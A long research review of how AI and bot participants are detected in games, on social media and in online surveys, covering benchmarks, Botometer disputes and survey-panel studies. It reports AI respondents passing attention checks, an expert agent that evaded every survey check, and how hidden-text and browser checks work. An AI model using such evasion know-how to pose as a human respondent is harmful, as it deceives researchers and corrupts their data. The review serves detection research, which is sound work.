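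*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that tried to hide AI players from people playing the game Avalon. Each game had three people and three AI players, and two games ran at once so that participants would see six people in the room, the number of players in each game. The paper reports that some of the 44 participants detected the AI players but does not give a detection rate.

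Prompting had its clearest effect in a cooperative game where partners described things to each other. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that 84% of people with a human partner believed the partner was human. Among people paired with GPT-5, only 12% believed this when it had its default instructions, but 59% did when the prompt told it to keep its descriptions short and use analogies. Compared with the 84% for human partners, these rates give a d′ of about 2.2 for the default version and 0.8 for the human-like one.

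People playing a strategy game did no better than chance at telling other human players from bots that modelled human behaviour (*Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, 2025). Each person knew that four of the seven other players were bots and three were human. They labelled 56.7% correctly, and calling everyone a bot would have scored 57.1%. The study had only eight human players, so it can't rule out that people have some ability to tell these bots from humans.

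A chess program can be recognizable because it plays too well, but some engines imitate ordinary players. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) asked 14 people to identify any bot in 20 recorded game segments. The bots included Stockfish, a very strong engine, set to several strengths, and Maia, which imitates human moves. Twelve people scored at least 70%, and the median among those twelve was 75%. The test was used to screen participants for another study, and the median for all 14 may have been lower. Half of the segments had no bot, and the paper's description suggests that only these offered "Neither" as an answer. If so, a participant who noticed this could have got them right without looking at the moves.

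### Why bots that earn money are easier to catch

Gold farmers make money from the same behaviour that makes their bots detectable. They earn more by playing longer, running more characters and spending more time on the most profitable task, and the gold has to reach an account that can sell it. Changing a bot's route barely reduces its income, but a bot that logs off for the night, wanders around and chats with strangers earns much less.

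A developer who wants an agent to pass as a person doesn't face this trade-off. The agent can control a single character, take breaks and make plausible mistakes. If judges notice something odd, the developer can fix it without losing income.

The evidence for this contrast is indirect, because software judged gold-farming bots from long records, while players judged human-like agents after a few minutes or a few games. Świechowski and Ślęzak offer a partial check. They trained a neural network to distinguish people from the built-in AI of Tactical Troops, a war game in which that AI has no money to earn. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, was 0.92 averaged over bots and people, compared with 0.58 for an earlier model with simpler features.

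Software can also recognise bots that aren't farming, at least when their developers wanted them to play well rather than seem human. In one match, the AI shot through its own soldier to kill the last enemy, a winning move that people rarely make. But the network mistook 19% of the human players for bots, which would be far too many for an operator that bans people.

Świechowski and Ślęzak suggest that the harder it is to build a human-like agent for a game, the easier it is to detect one. In rock-paper-scissors, a judge has almost no evidence to use, because even random moves are reasonable. In role-playing games, people can explore, trade, talk and waste time, so a convincing agent would have to do all of these too, even though most of them would earn a gold farmer nothing.

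## Finding bots on social media

Social media companies can see how each account logs in and what it does, much as game operators can. But most published research on social bots (accounts run wholly or partly by software) comes from outsiders, who see only what the platform makes available. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) notes that platforms remove many accounts but keep their methods secret. When Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter (now X), the company estimated that bots made up less than 5% of the users it earned money from. Musk said the share was much higher, and outsiders didn't have the data to determine who was right.

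### What a detector can see

An outsider has four main kinds of evidence about an account: its profile, the timing and type of its posts, their text, and its network of contacts. Detectors use this evidence at different levels:

- Account-level detectors judge each account separately, by comparing its features with those of known bots and known people.
- Network-level detectors also consider who follows, mentions or reposts whom. A bot may have a convincing profile but be connected mostly to other bots, or follow many people who don't follow it back.
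- Group-level detectors look for sets of accounts that behave too much alike, whether or not they are connected. Like NC's recent systems for games, they usually need no labelled examples.

Some group-level methods can detect signs of bots in a group without identifying which accounts are bots. One method compares the joining dates and follower counts of everyone who shared a post with those of an ordinary group of users. An unusual pattern suggests that someone has added fake accounts to the group.

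### Botometer and the bots that looked human

The best-known account-level detector is Botometer, which Indiana University released as BotOrNot? in 2014. The original version measured more than 1,000 features of a Twitter account and was trained on 15,000 examples of bots and 15,000 of people. Later versions combined several classifiers, each trained on one type of bot. The tool reportedly eventually received hundreds of thousands of queries a day, and social scientists used it to separate bots from people before studying either.

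In an early case, a marketing firm working for a losing candidate in a Rome mayoral election ran almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts. Each had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of followers. The accounts posted a few times a day, mostly quotations, songs and YouTube videos, and some people tried to talk to them. But whenever the candidate posted, all of the accounts retweeted the message within minutes.

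Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, studied these accounts and two other groups they had found in use, one advertising a mobile app and the other products on Amazon. They recruited 247 Twitter users to label more than 4,000 accounts, one at a time, as spambots or genuine. At least three people judged each account. By majority vote, they caught 1,385 of 1,516 older spambots (91%) but only 328 of 1,393 newer ones (24%), and wrongly flagged 110 of 1,377 genuine accounts (8%). These figures give a d′ of about 2.8 for the older spambots and 0.7 for the newer ones.

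The result for older spambots probably overstates how well people detect them, because the researchers kept only contributors who did well on test questions that used older spambots. The poor result for newer spambots is harder to dismiss, since these contributors had shown they could do the easier task of detecting older ones.

Cresci and colleagues also compared the crowd with several detectors, including two that work on groups of accounts. One clusters accounts by how they use links, hashtags, mentions and retweets. The other, called digital DNA, turns each account's history into a string with one letter per action, such as O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply. It then looks for long sequences that many accounts share. Two people may easily share a short sequence like ORRPO, but hundreds of accounts with the same very long sequence are probably run by the same program.

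| Judge | What it examines | Rome bots caught | Amazon bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | Single accounts | 8% | 51% |
| BotOrNot? | Single accounts | 21% | 95% |
| Clustering | Groups | 94% | 94% |
| Digital DNA | Groups | 97% | 86% |

The Twitter users flagged about 8% of genuine accounts too, so they could not tell the Rome bots from people at all. Digital DNA flagged about 2% of the genuine accounts in that test. BotOrNot? caught a larger share of the Amazon bots than digital DNA did, but more than a third of the accounts it flagged were genuine. Looking at accounts in groups helps most when the individual accounts are well disguised.

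The group methods had an advantage, because the researchers had decided which accounts were bots by comparing each suspect with all the others. A bot that behaved differently from the rest might never have entered the test. The crowd may also have done worse because it had no tools. *VASSL* (2019) reports that people labelled spambots significantly better with a visual analysis tool.

### What coordination proves

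Coordination can reveal bots because unrelated people rarely act in unison for long. If ten keen supporters of a candidate each retweet one in five of the candidate's posts within five minutes, and they act independently, all ten will retweet the same post that quickly only about once in ten million posts. Ten accounts that do so every time must have something in common.

The operator can't easily remove evidence of coordination by making each account more lifelike. The accounts work together towards a goal, such as making a candidate look popular, and spreading out their actions makes them less useful. Gold farmers face a similar trade-off.

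Coordinated accounts may be run by people rather than software, though. Supporters may share a message at the same time because they have alerts switched on, or because they agreed in a group chat to share it at noon. Coordination is strong evidence of a common cause or plan but weaker evidence of automation. It would also appear in campaigns where real people post messages written by a central AI system. Showing that software runs the accounts requires further evidence, such as activity around the clock. As in games, methods that look for coordinated groups also miss an AI participant that works alone.

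### Benchmarks that one question can solve

Account-level classifiers need labelled accounts to learn from, and researchers have published many collections of them. One of the most widely used is TwiBot-20, which was followed by TwiBot-22. To build TwiBot-20, researchers started from well-known Twitter users, followed their connections outwards and hired workers to label the accounts they reached. The collection has 4,646 bots and 3,632 people.

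Detectors often achieve nearly perfect scores on such collections. Hays and colleagues investigated whether this was due to good detectors or easy collections. They trained decision trees, which sort accounts using a series of yes/no questions, and allowed at most four questions per account. On most of the collections, these simple trees came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy.

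On TwiBot-20, checking only whether an account had Twitter's verified badge gave 82% accuracy. The dataset's creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human, and had included many of them because they started collecting from well-known users. On the collection that Cresci's team published in 2017, checking only whether an account had used the word "earthquake" gave 98% accuracy. The genuine accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had contacted people after they tweeted that word. In a third collection, from 2011, the date an account was created was a strong clue, because the researchers had used decoy accounts to attract spammers and had caught mostly new accounts.

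A detector that relies on such clues is likely to fail elsewhere. Hays and colleagues trained a more flexible classifier on all the collections but one, then tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of bots and humans labelled correctly. Random guessing scores 50%. With TwiBot-20 left out, the classifier scored 78% on the collections it had trained on and 55% on TwiBot-20. It did well on a left-out collection only when that collection shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The classifier used four counts, such as followers and posts, so a detector with more information might do somewhat better on new collections.

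Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) replied to this and other criticism in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. The team included people who had built Botometer and the 2017 collection. They argue that bias in the data is largely unavoidable. Bots come in botnets, which are groups that one operator creates for one purpose, so the members naturally resemble each other. Many botnets also remain undiscovered, so nobody can draw a random sample of all bots. They also object that Hays's team tested only classifiers trained on labelled accounts, a type already known to transfer poorly, and then criticised bot detection as a whole. In their view, rules based on features such as the verified badge are unrealistic detectors that make better ones look weaker than they are.

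The objection about scope is fair, since the experiments didn't test group methods such as digital DNA. The complaint about unrealistic rules is irrelevant, because Hays's team never proposed using them. The rules show that a detector can score well on a benchmark by learning the wrong thing. Botnets can't explain the earthquake clue either, because it was a peculiarity of the people in the collection.

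The two sides agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. The reply lists the belief that bot detection is solved as its first "misconception", and says that no single detector can catch every type of bot.

### Whether the accounts Botometer flagged were bots

Researchers also dispute what Botometer's scores mean. The tool gives each account a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which to call it a bot. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) summarises a critique by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser, who found that even cautious thresholds can label many people as bots and many bots as people. They also found that results for the same accounts changed over time as their activity varied. A researcher who repeats a study later may therefore count different accounts as bots, even if the same people still run them.

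In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots, mostly based on Botometer scores, and reported that they found no bots among them. They concluded that such studies had actually investigated false alarms. They also argued that the usual way of estimating how common bots are is flawed in principle. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate will report that 5% of accounts are bots even in a population that has none.

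In their reply, the builders dispute how Gallwitz and Kreil chose and labelled accounts. They say that Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on prominent people, such as members of Congress and Nobel laureates, who are not typical users. They also say that the two counted suspended accounts and automatic news feeds as human, and published no rules for labelling. In one case, according to the builders, Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04% of a set of accounts, and it was not the set used in the original study.

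Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Gallwitz and Kreil use "social bot" for an automated account that a malicious actor runs to manipulate public opinion. In the reply, the term means any account that is at least partly automated. Flagging an account that automatically posts a news agency's headlines is therefore correct under the reply's definition but a false alarm under Gallwitz and Kreil's. Even if Botometer detected automation perfectly, its scores could not show whether someone was using an account to manipulate public opinion.

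Cresci and colleagues defend the research by pointing out that platforms have removed accounts that researchers had identified as malicious bots, and that some findings later matched removals the platforms had made independently. This supports the research, but it doesn't show how many people the same methods would have flagged as bots. They also mention proposals to look for coordinated manipulation instead of bots. Investigators would then not have to decide whether each account was automated, but they would still have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary campaigning.

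Bot-detection errors can bias even studies that aren't about bots. *Social Bots* (2023), a guide by Botometer's builders, covers how to find bots in a dataset and possibly remove them. If the detection tool tends to mistake one group of people for bots, removing the flagged accounts will leave that group under-represented. In *FATe of Bots*, Ng, Pan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 papers on detection methods and concluded that many training datasets come from X, concern political events and are mostly in English. They warn that some demographic groups are more likely than others to be labelled bots, and that people can lose their accounts as a result.

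### Accounts run by language models

Most established bot-detection datasets predate the wide use of large language models. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) describes a detector trained on 15 datasets, only one of which, Fox8-23, was assembled to study bots run by language models.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, designed a detector specifically for such bots. It combines text and behaviour in four steps:

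1. GPT-2, an early language model, turns the text of the profile, such as the name and biography, into a list of numbers that represents its content and style.
2. The software writes the account's history as a string of Os, Rs and Ps, much as digital DNA does, and compresses it like a computer file. Repetitive histories shrink more than varied ones.
3. Two statistical detectors of machine-written text, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, score every post. The software summarises these scores for each account, for example by their average and spread.
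4. A neural network processes the results of the second and third steps together with numerical profile data, such as follower counts. A final network combines its output with the numbers from GPT-2 and labels the account as a bot or a person.

Wang and colleagues tested their detector, TRACE-Bot, on two collections. Fox8-23 has 1,140 bots found on Twitter and 1,140 people. BotSim-24 has 1,906 bots researchers created in a simulation and 1,000 people. TRACE-Bot was 98.46% accurate on Fox8-23 and 97.50% accurate on BotSim-24. The Fox8-23 result corresponds to missing three of 228 bots in the test set and wrongly flagging four of 228 people. On BotSim-24, the false alarm rate works out to about 4.5%.

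The researchers also removed some of the detector's information to see what mattered.

| Information used | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Posting behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Scores for machine-written text only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Profile data alone did as well as the full detector on Fox8-23 and slightly better on BotSim-24, so these results don't show that the method's main idea, combining text and behaviour, is needed. The profiles might reveal how the accounts were collected. The people in Fox8-23 come from four collections dating from about 2017 to 2019, while the bots are more recent. Because the profile data include each account's creation date, the detector might partly be separating older accounts from newer ones, though the paper doesn't show that this happened. A simple check would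 be to test how well the creation date alone separates the groups. Collecting people and bots from the same period would be a better one.

The researchers assigned accounts to training and test sets at random, which could also have helped the detector. If one operator ran many of the Fox8-23 bots, some would have been in each set, and the detector could have identified the test bots by that operator's habits. Testing it on whole botnets left out of training would show whether it can find bots from a new operator.

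Leakage occurs when a detector benefits in testing from information it wouldn't have in real use. In a 2023 reply, Cresci and colleagues describe two forms of it in bot research: learning the peculiarities of known botnets, and learning how the accounts were collected. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in the review *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, also caution that accuracies above 98% come from specific benchmarks and controlled experiments, and that other studies find that some bots using language models evade detection. *Navigating Ambiguities* (2026), a review of methods in communication research, recommends combining several methods and agreeing on common standards.

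The accuracy of the other detectors that Wang's team tested depended heavily on the choice of bots. One was 96% accurate on Fox8-23 but only 63% on BotSim-24. Collections of bots found in use leave out any that escaped detection, and bots made by researchers may not resemble those that operators use.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) argue that existing detectors of AI-written text often fail on real platforms, mainly for lack of messages reliably labelled as human or AI. To create such data, they had AI imitate real social media users and paired its messages with human ones, in several languages and from several platforms. If the pairs are well matched, a detector trained on them can't succeed just by recognising differences in topic or period. It would still need to be tested on messages from actual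 bot operators.

Simply asking a language model to judge accounts has not worked well on TwiBot-20. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, report that the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models was 51% accurate without examples and 46% with four. The larger one was 56% accurate, about the same as calling every account a bot and far below the 82% from checking for a verified badge. These models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. La Gatta et al. also applied detectors trained on older collections, without retraining, to bots from their own experiment. Researchers made those bots too, but this is a more realistic test than holding back part of a familiar collection.

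### Bots that Reddit users recognised

Reddit users often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to automated accounts, and two websites have collected these votes. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) used the votes to identify 3,389 bots with at least ten votes each. It grouped them into 18 types by features such as posting times, vocabulary and topics. The types include bots for moderation, gaming and politics.

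The number of active bots on Reddit peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before the company announced that it would charge for access to its data interface. The mix of bot types stayed much the same. Reddit's official moderation bot, AutoModerator, became about ten times as active as all the other bots combined.

Users found all these bots in use, but most were helpful and openly automated. A list of bots that users recognised leaves out any they failed to recognise, and covert accounts like those on r/changemyview would be unlikely to appear on it. Sun and colleagues therefore caution against reading the decline as evidence of less automation on Reddit. Language models may have made bots harder to recognise, in which case the list would shrink even if the number of bots grew.

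The study is more useful as a reminder that much of what an automation detector finds on Reddit will be moderation bots and other services that communities want. A tester who counts all of these as hits could report a high hit rate without finding any bots that pose as people.

### Checks that outsiders can no longer make

Much of this research depended on free access to platform data. In their 2017 study, Cresci and colleagues used Twitter's data interface to check whether each account in their collection was still active. Twitter had suspended 73% of a set of purchased fake followers but less than 5% of each group of newer spambots. This gave the researchers an outside check on how well the company enforced its own rules.

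Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023. Reddit also restricted access, and Meta announced it would close CrowdTangle, a tool for studying Facebook and Instagram. Cresci and colleagues say these changes make it much harder to collect new examples of bots, follow their activity and train new classifiers. The changes hardly affect people who run bots, because they don't need research access. The restrictions also help explain why new detectors are still tested on accounts collected years ago.

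The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, and TikTok, Meta and Google have set up access programmes. According to the builders' reply, these programmes offer much less access than researchers had before, and the approval process is strict and opaque. Mastodon and Bluesky are more open, but a detector that works there would have to be tested separately on X or Facebook, where the users and bots may be quite different.

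Even with full access to public posts, researchers would still need a reliable way to know which accounts are bots. Login and device records could help show whether one operator controls a group of accounts, but the platforms hold them. Hays and colleagues call on platforms to give researchers rich data and reliable labels. To check for people wrongly flagged as bots, researchers would need data on ordinary accounts that the platform had never suspected, as well as on those it had removed.

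## Finding AI respondents in online surveys

Survey researchers write the questions, so unlike outsiders who study social media, they can test every participant. Most online surveys recruit from panels, which are pools of people who have signed up with a company to answer surveys for money. The payment gives people a reason to cheat. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) estimates that an AI respondent can complete a typical survey for about five cents, so whoever runs the AI would keep about 97% of a $1.50 payment.

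People were cheating survey panels long before AI could answer surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Leib Litman, a co-founder of the panel company CloudResearch, found online groups that trade advice on getting into surveys and Facebook posts offering panel accounts for sale. Many of the usual checks were a response to human cheats and careless participants.

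### What the usual checks were designed to catch

| Check | Example | Intended target |
|---|---|---|
| Attention question | "Choose 'strongly disagree' here" | People who don't read the questions |
| Impossible claim | "Have you ever visited the moon?" | People who agree with everything or click at random |
| Completion time | Finishing a ten-minute survey in two minutes | People who rush |
| Open answer | "Explain your choice in a sentence" | Simple bots and people who don't understand the question |
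| Reverse shibboleth, a task that is easy for a language model but hard for people | Quoting the US Constitution word for word | Language models that answer as well as they can |
| Hidden text | An instruction in white letters on a white background | Programs that read the page's code |
| Visual puzzle | Judging which of two lines is longer | Models that misread altered versions of familiar images |
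| Browser and device signals | Typing rhythm, mouse movements, location | Software operating the page, and duplicate accounts |

The first three checks test whether a person is paying attention. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out that such safeguards were never meant to stop an opponent that adapts to them. Failing an attention question is also poor evidence of AI, because people often fail them too. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* reports that 4% of respondents failed the first attention question they reached and 24% failed the second. A language model that processes every word should pass more reliably than a person.

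Open-ended questions used to be the standard way to catch bots, because older bots could tick boxes but not write a sensible explanation. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that this may no longer work against language models. Some researchers have since used hidden text. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), a request for general feedback included an invisible instruction to name hazelnut as a favourite ice cream, and the researchers excluded anyone who did.

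### What Westwood's AI respondent could do

In a study published in PNAS in November 2025, Dartmouth College political scientist Sean Westwood gave an AI respondent 20 attention checks 300 times each, with a new invented identity each time. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. The full study contains 43,800 evaluations, but most of them were not attention checks.

The AI respondent never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president. It declined 97.7% of the reverse shibboleths. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. It had weaknesses, such as naming 75% of US state capitals correctly, a score Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical respondent.

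Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 false responses, depending on the poll, could have changed the apparent leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. So few are enough in a close race because the polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, and a one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 people. Westwood didn't interfere with any real poll. He notes that an attacker would need accounts on the panel and would have to be selected for the poll, and that polls that recruit from lists of addresses are probably immune.

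AI respondents could also distort results without anyone intending it. In a replication of an experiment on support for military strikes, the AI respondent worked out the hypothesis in over 84% of trials. The predicted effect was 22 percentage points larger in its answers than in the original human sample. An AI respondent might therefore exaggerate the effect the researcher hoped for, unlike careless people, who usually add random noise that makes a real effect harder to find.

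Two features of the study limit what it shows about real panels. To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without having the software fill in survey pages, so the 99.8% measures the content of the answers, not whether a platform would detect the software. He also didn't compare the answers with a large human sample. He says he doesn't claim that AI respondents dominate survey panels.

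### The panel companies' reply

In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the panel company Prolific, replied that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a platform. He explains that companies like his verify identities, keep months or years of each participant's history, and look for odd patterns across accounts. They also limit each person to one account and ration the surveys on offer, so a cheat earns little before risking a permanent ban.

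Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) add in *Reply to Westwood*, a letter that Gordon co-wrote and PNAS rejected, that Westwood confuses three threats: people who use AI for some answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate on a panel without human help. They argue that he demonstrated only the second. They also complain that he withheld his code. Westwood released the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse.

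Prolific has tested its own checker, which looks for signs that software is operating the browser. Five AI agents, one of them built by Prolific, each completed a survey 25 times. People completed another 124 surveys. The checker caught all 125 AI surveys and flagged none of the human ones, Gordon said in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. With only 124 human surveys, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. The AI surveys came from only five agents, so the test provides little evidence of how well the checker would detect an agent with a new design.

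CloudResearch reports even less trouble in practice. In *The AI Bot Threat to Survey Research*, written the week after Westwood's paper appeared, the company says it reviewed 300 million surveys in a year without confirming a single case of an autonomous AI agent completing one. Every day it catches inattentive people, duplicate accounts, simple scripts, and answers pasted from ChatGPT. But its count would miss any agent that its system failed to detect.

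Litman argues that most apparent bots are dishonest people. Between 2018 and 2023, his team studied respondents with a record of poor data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. It showed them pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, and 96% gave the Indian name ("brinjal"). The team also invited people whose surveys looked automated to video interviews, and met real people, often with little English, who were taking surveys for the money. This is strong evidence against the earlier scare about bots, but it predates AI agents that could convincingly complete whole surveys.

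Both companies sell access to survey participants and sell or promote their own detection tools, so they would lose business if researchers stopped trusting online panels. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises to refund double the cost of an AI response when the company's own checker flags it, so Prolific pays nothing for AI responses that the checker misses.

Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on the Prolific study. He told Retraction Watch that the company had a financial stake in the outcome, and that nobody could verify its claims because it hadn't opened the checker to outside researchers. In the Association for Psychological Science article, he accepts that the most common form of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for money. But he argues that if a professor of government can build such an agent, organised groups seeking profit certainly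 can.

### Where the two sides actually disagree

The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest about what an AI respondent can do. Gordon accepts that Westwood showed what is technically possible. When Gordon's team gave its survey to AI models, the models did better than people on nearly every measure of data quality.

Westwood's experiments provide no evidence about how many AI respondents survey panels contain.

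The remaining dispute is about which kind of check matters. Westwood mostly tested checks on answers, while Prolific tested a check on the browser. An agent can write perfect answers and still be detected by how it operates the page, so Westwood's 99.8% pass rate is compatible with Prolific's checker catching every agent. Running Westwood's complete agent against Prolific's checker would be a much better test of their disagreement. Gordon has publicly invited Westwood to do this, but for the test to be independent, outsiders would also need to be able to examine the checker.

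Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) come closest to a neutral test in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave commercial AI agents an extended version of Westwood's prompt and had them take a survey with several kinds of check. The checks caught every agent that worked without human help. This suggests that the prompt alone isn't enough to escape detection, although the agents didn't use Westwood's own software for filling in pages.

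### Estimates of how many respondents are AI

Zhang and colleagues also produced the best independent estimate of how common AI respondents are. They first tried 12 checks on 211 people who took the survey in person and on three commercial AI agents. Five checks worked well, with fewer than 2% of the people but more than 40% of the agents failing each one. These were typing patterns, a multi-part reverse shibboleth, two hidden instructions, and reCAPTCHA, Google's bot detector. Some other checks were useless because more than 16% of the people failed them.

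The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms and counted anyone who failed at least one of the five checks as possibly AI.

| Source | Respondents | Failed the typing check | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
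| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The failure rates in the last column can't be read as the share of AI respondents, because people sometimes fail too. If people online failed as rarely as people in person, and every AI failed, the share of AI respondents would be about 4% on Prolific, 9% on Connect and 40% on MTurk. But people at home can look up answers or paste text, which could make them fail some checks, so these estimates may be too high. Prolific's 6.0% failure rate isn't statistically distinguishable from the 2.4% among people tested in person. In a commentary in the same journal, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) interpret the results as confirming significant numbers of AI bots on all the major platforms, but the Prolific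 figure doesn't support that conclusion for Prolific.

The figures would be too low if the checks missed sophisticated agents. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that could avoid detection. The checks caught all six agents whose designers didn't know what was in the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew every check and could practise on the survey. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. It would have been no use for making money, but someone trying to influence a poll might accept the loss.

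The Prolific-led study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, is larger and found fewer agents. It recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11–16% of those from MTurk, but no more than 1% from any other platform. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so the researchers think they came from traditional scripts rather than language models. Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, and a third used to advise the company.

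The two studies' results probably differ partly because they counted different things. Prolific mainly checked for automation in the browser, whereas Zhang and colleagues also counted people who gave suspiciously good answers. Prolific's team also chose participants with high approval ratings. Both studies found far more suspicious responses on MTurk than on any other platform. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

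A third estimate comes from Conjointly, another company that sells surveys. *We went looking for survey bots. Here's what we found* (Gasior, 2026) describes giving 200 US respondents visual tasks that people usually pass and language models usually fail. One task alters a familiar optical illusion so that one line really is longer, but models tend to give the textbook answer that the lines are equal.

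Gasior combined each respondent's results with an assumed share of bots to calculate the probability that the respondent was a bot. Assuming 5% bots produced eight suspects, and assuming 25% produced 16. Many of the suspects had rushed, which Gasior takes as a sign of a careless human. He concludes that at most 2–3% of respondents were bots, but removing the fast suspects from his published counts leaves four to ten, or 2–5% of respondents. The company had already removed 109 other respondents through its usual quality checks, so the estimate doesn't cover everyone who tried to take part.

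Unusual data alone can't show how many bots there are. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested in early 2026 that odd response times in one of their datasets might mean bots had entered Prolific. Chetverikov objected in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that unusual response times don't imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues conceded in their reply, *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that their markers were insufficient, but maintained that online studies are still vulnerable.

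Removing suspicious respondents can also make survey data less accurate. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared trap questions, CloudResearch's screening system and matching people to voter records, using a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 people from November 2024. It covered all bogus respondents, not only AI. Removing them generally improved the data, but no method was reliable by itself, and matching to voter records increased error because it removed genuine people.

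### People who answer with AI help

A check for automated browsing probably won't flag someone who reads the questions but asks a chatbot for some of the answers, because a human is operating the page. How much this matters depends on the study. Help with spelling may do little harm to a study of opinions, but *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that when AI shapes the response and not just its wording, the data look human but contain distortions from the model.

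AI help also weakens checks on answers. CloudResearch notes that a click-farm worker with limited English can now use AI to write fluent, relevant replies. Janet Xu of the Stanford Graduate School of Business says researchers notice subtler signs, such as longer answers, fewer typing errors and a lack of the usual snark. She and two colleagues surveyed about 800 Prolific users, and nearly a third reported using language models in some of their survey work.

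That figure counts people who have ever done it, so it is weak evidence of how many answers are affected. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Guntuku, 2026) provides more direct evidence by matching 712,930 survey submissions to chat histories donated by weekly ChatGPT users on a research platform. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they had done so in only 1% of submissions. The rate showed no detectable increase over more than three years, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

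The 1% could be too high, because weekly ChatGPT users probably use it more than other participants do. It could also be too low, because people who rely on it heavily to cheat may be less willing to donate their histories, and the histories don't show the use of other chatbots. The figure is still better evidence than counts of copying and pasting, such as the one in the pilot by Rilla and colleagues.

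The platform did little to discourage AI help. Workers were almost always paid for assisted submissions, even when the study prohibited AI. Half of these submissions involved closed questions, which the platform's AI-text detector didn't cover.

Sometimes a person and an agent share the work more evenly. When people helped commercial agents through the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the five checks caught 67% to 100% of attempts, depending on the agent. The researchers warn that their checks may not catch people who use AI only to improve their own answers.

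## Measuring whether detection gets harder as models improve

Each test so far scores particular models at a particular time. Establishing a trend requires repeated measurements with the same method, and hardly anyone has made them, so lining up the existing scores by date doesn't reliably show whether detection is getting harder.

### How to build a series

To find out whether AI participants are getting harder to detect, a tester should change only the model between tests. The protocol, including the format, time limit, answer options and source of judges, should stay the same.

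Judges may change even if the tester recruits them the same way, because they have spent another year using chatbots. The tester can detect this by including the same old AI system in every round. If d′ against that system rises by 0.3, the judges have improved or the conditions have become easier, and the tester should subtract about 0.3 from any change in d′ between the previous model and the new one.

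GPT-5 seemed less convincing than GPT-4.5 in two tests by Jones and Bergen, but the difference could easily be due to chance after adjusting for the change in LLaMa's results. Among Prolific workers, d′ was about −1.00 against GPT-4.5 in the five-minute games and −0.32 against GPT-5 in the 15-minute games, a difference of 0.68. d′ against LLaMa, which had the same persona prompt in both tests, also rose, from −0.54 to −0.21. Subtracting that rise leaves a difference of 0.35 between the GPT models.

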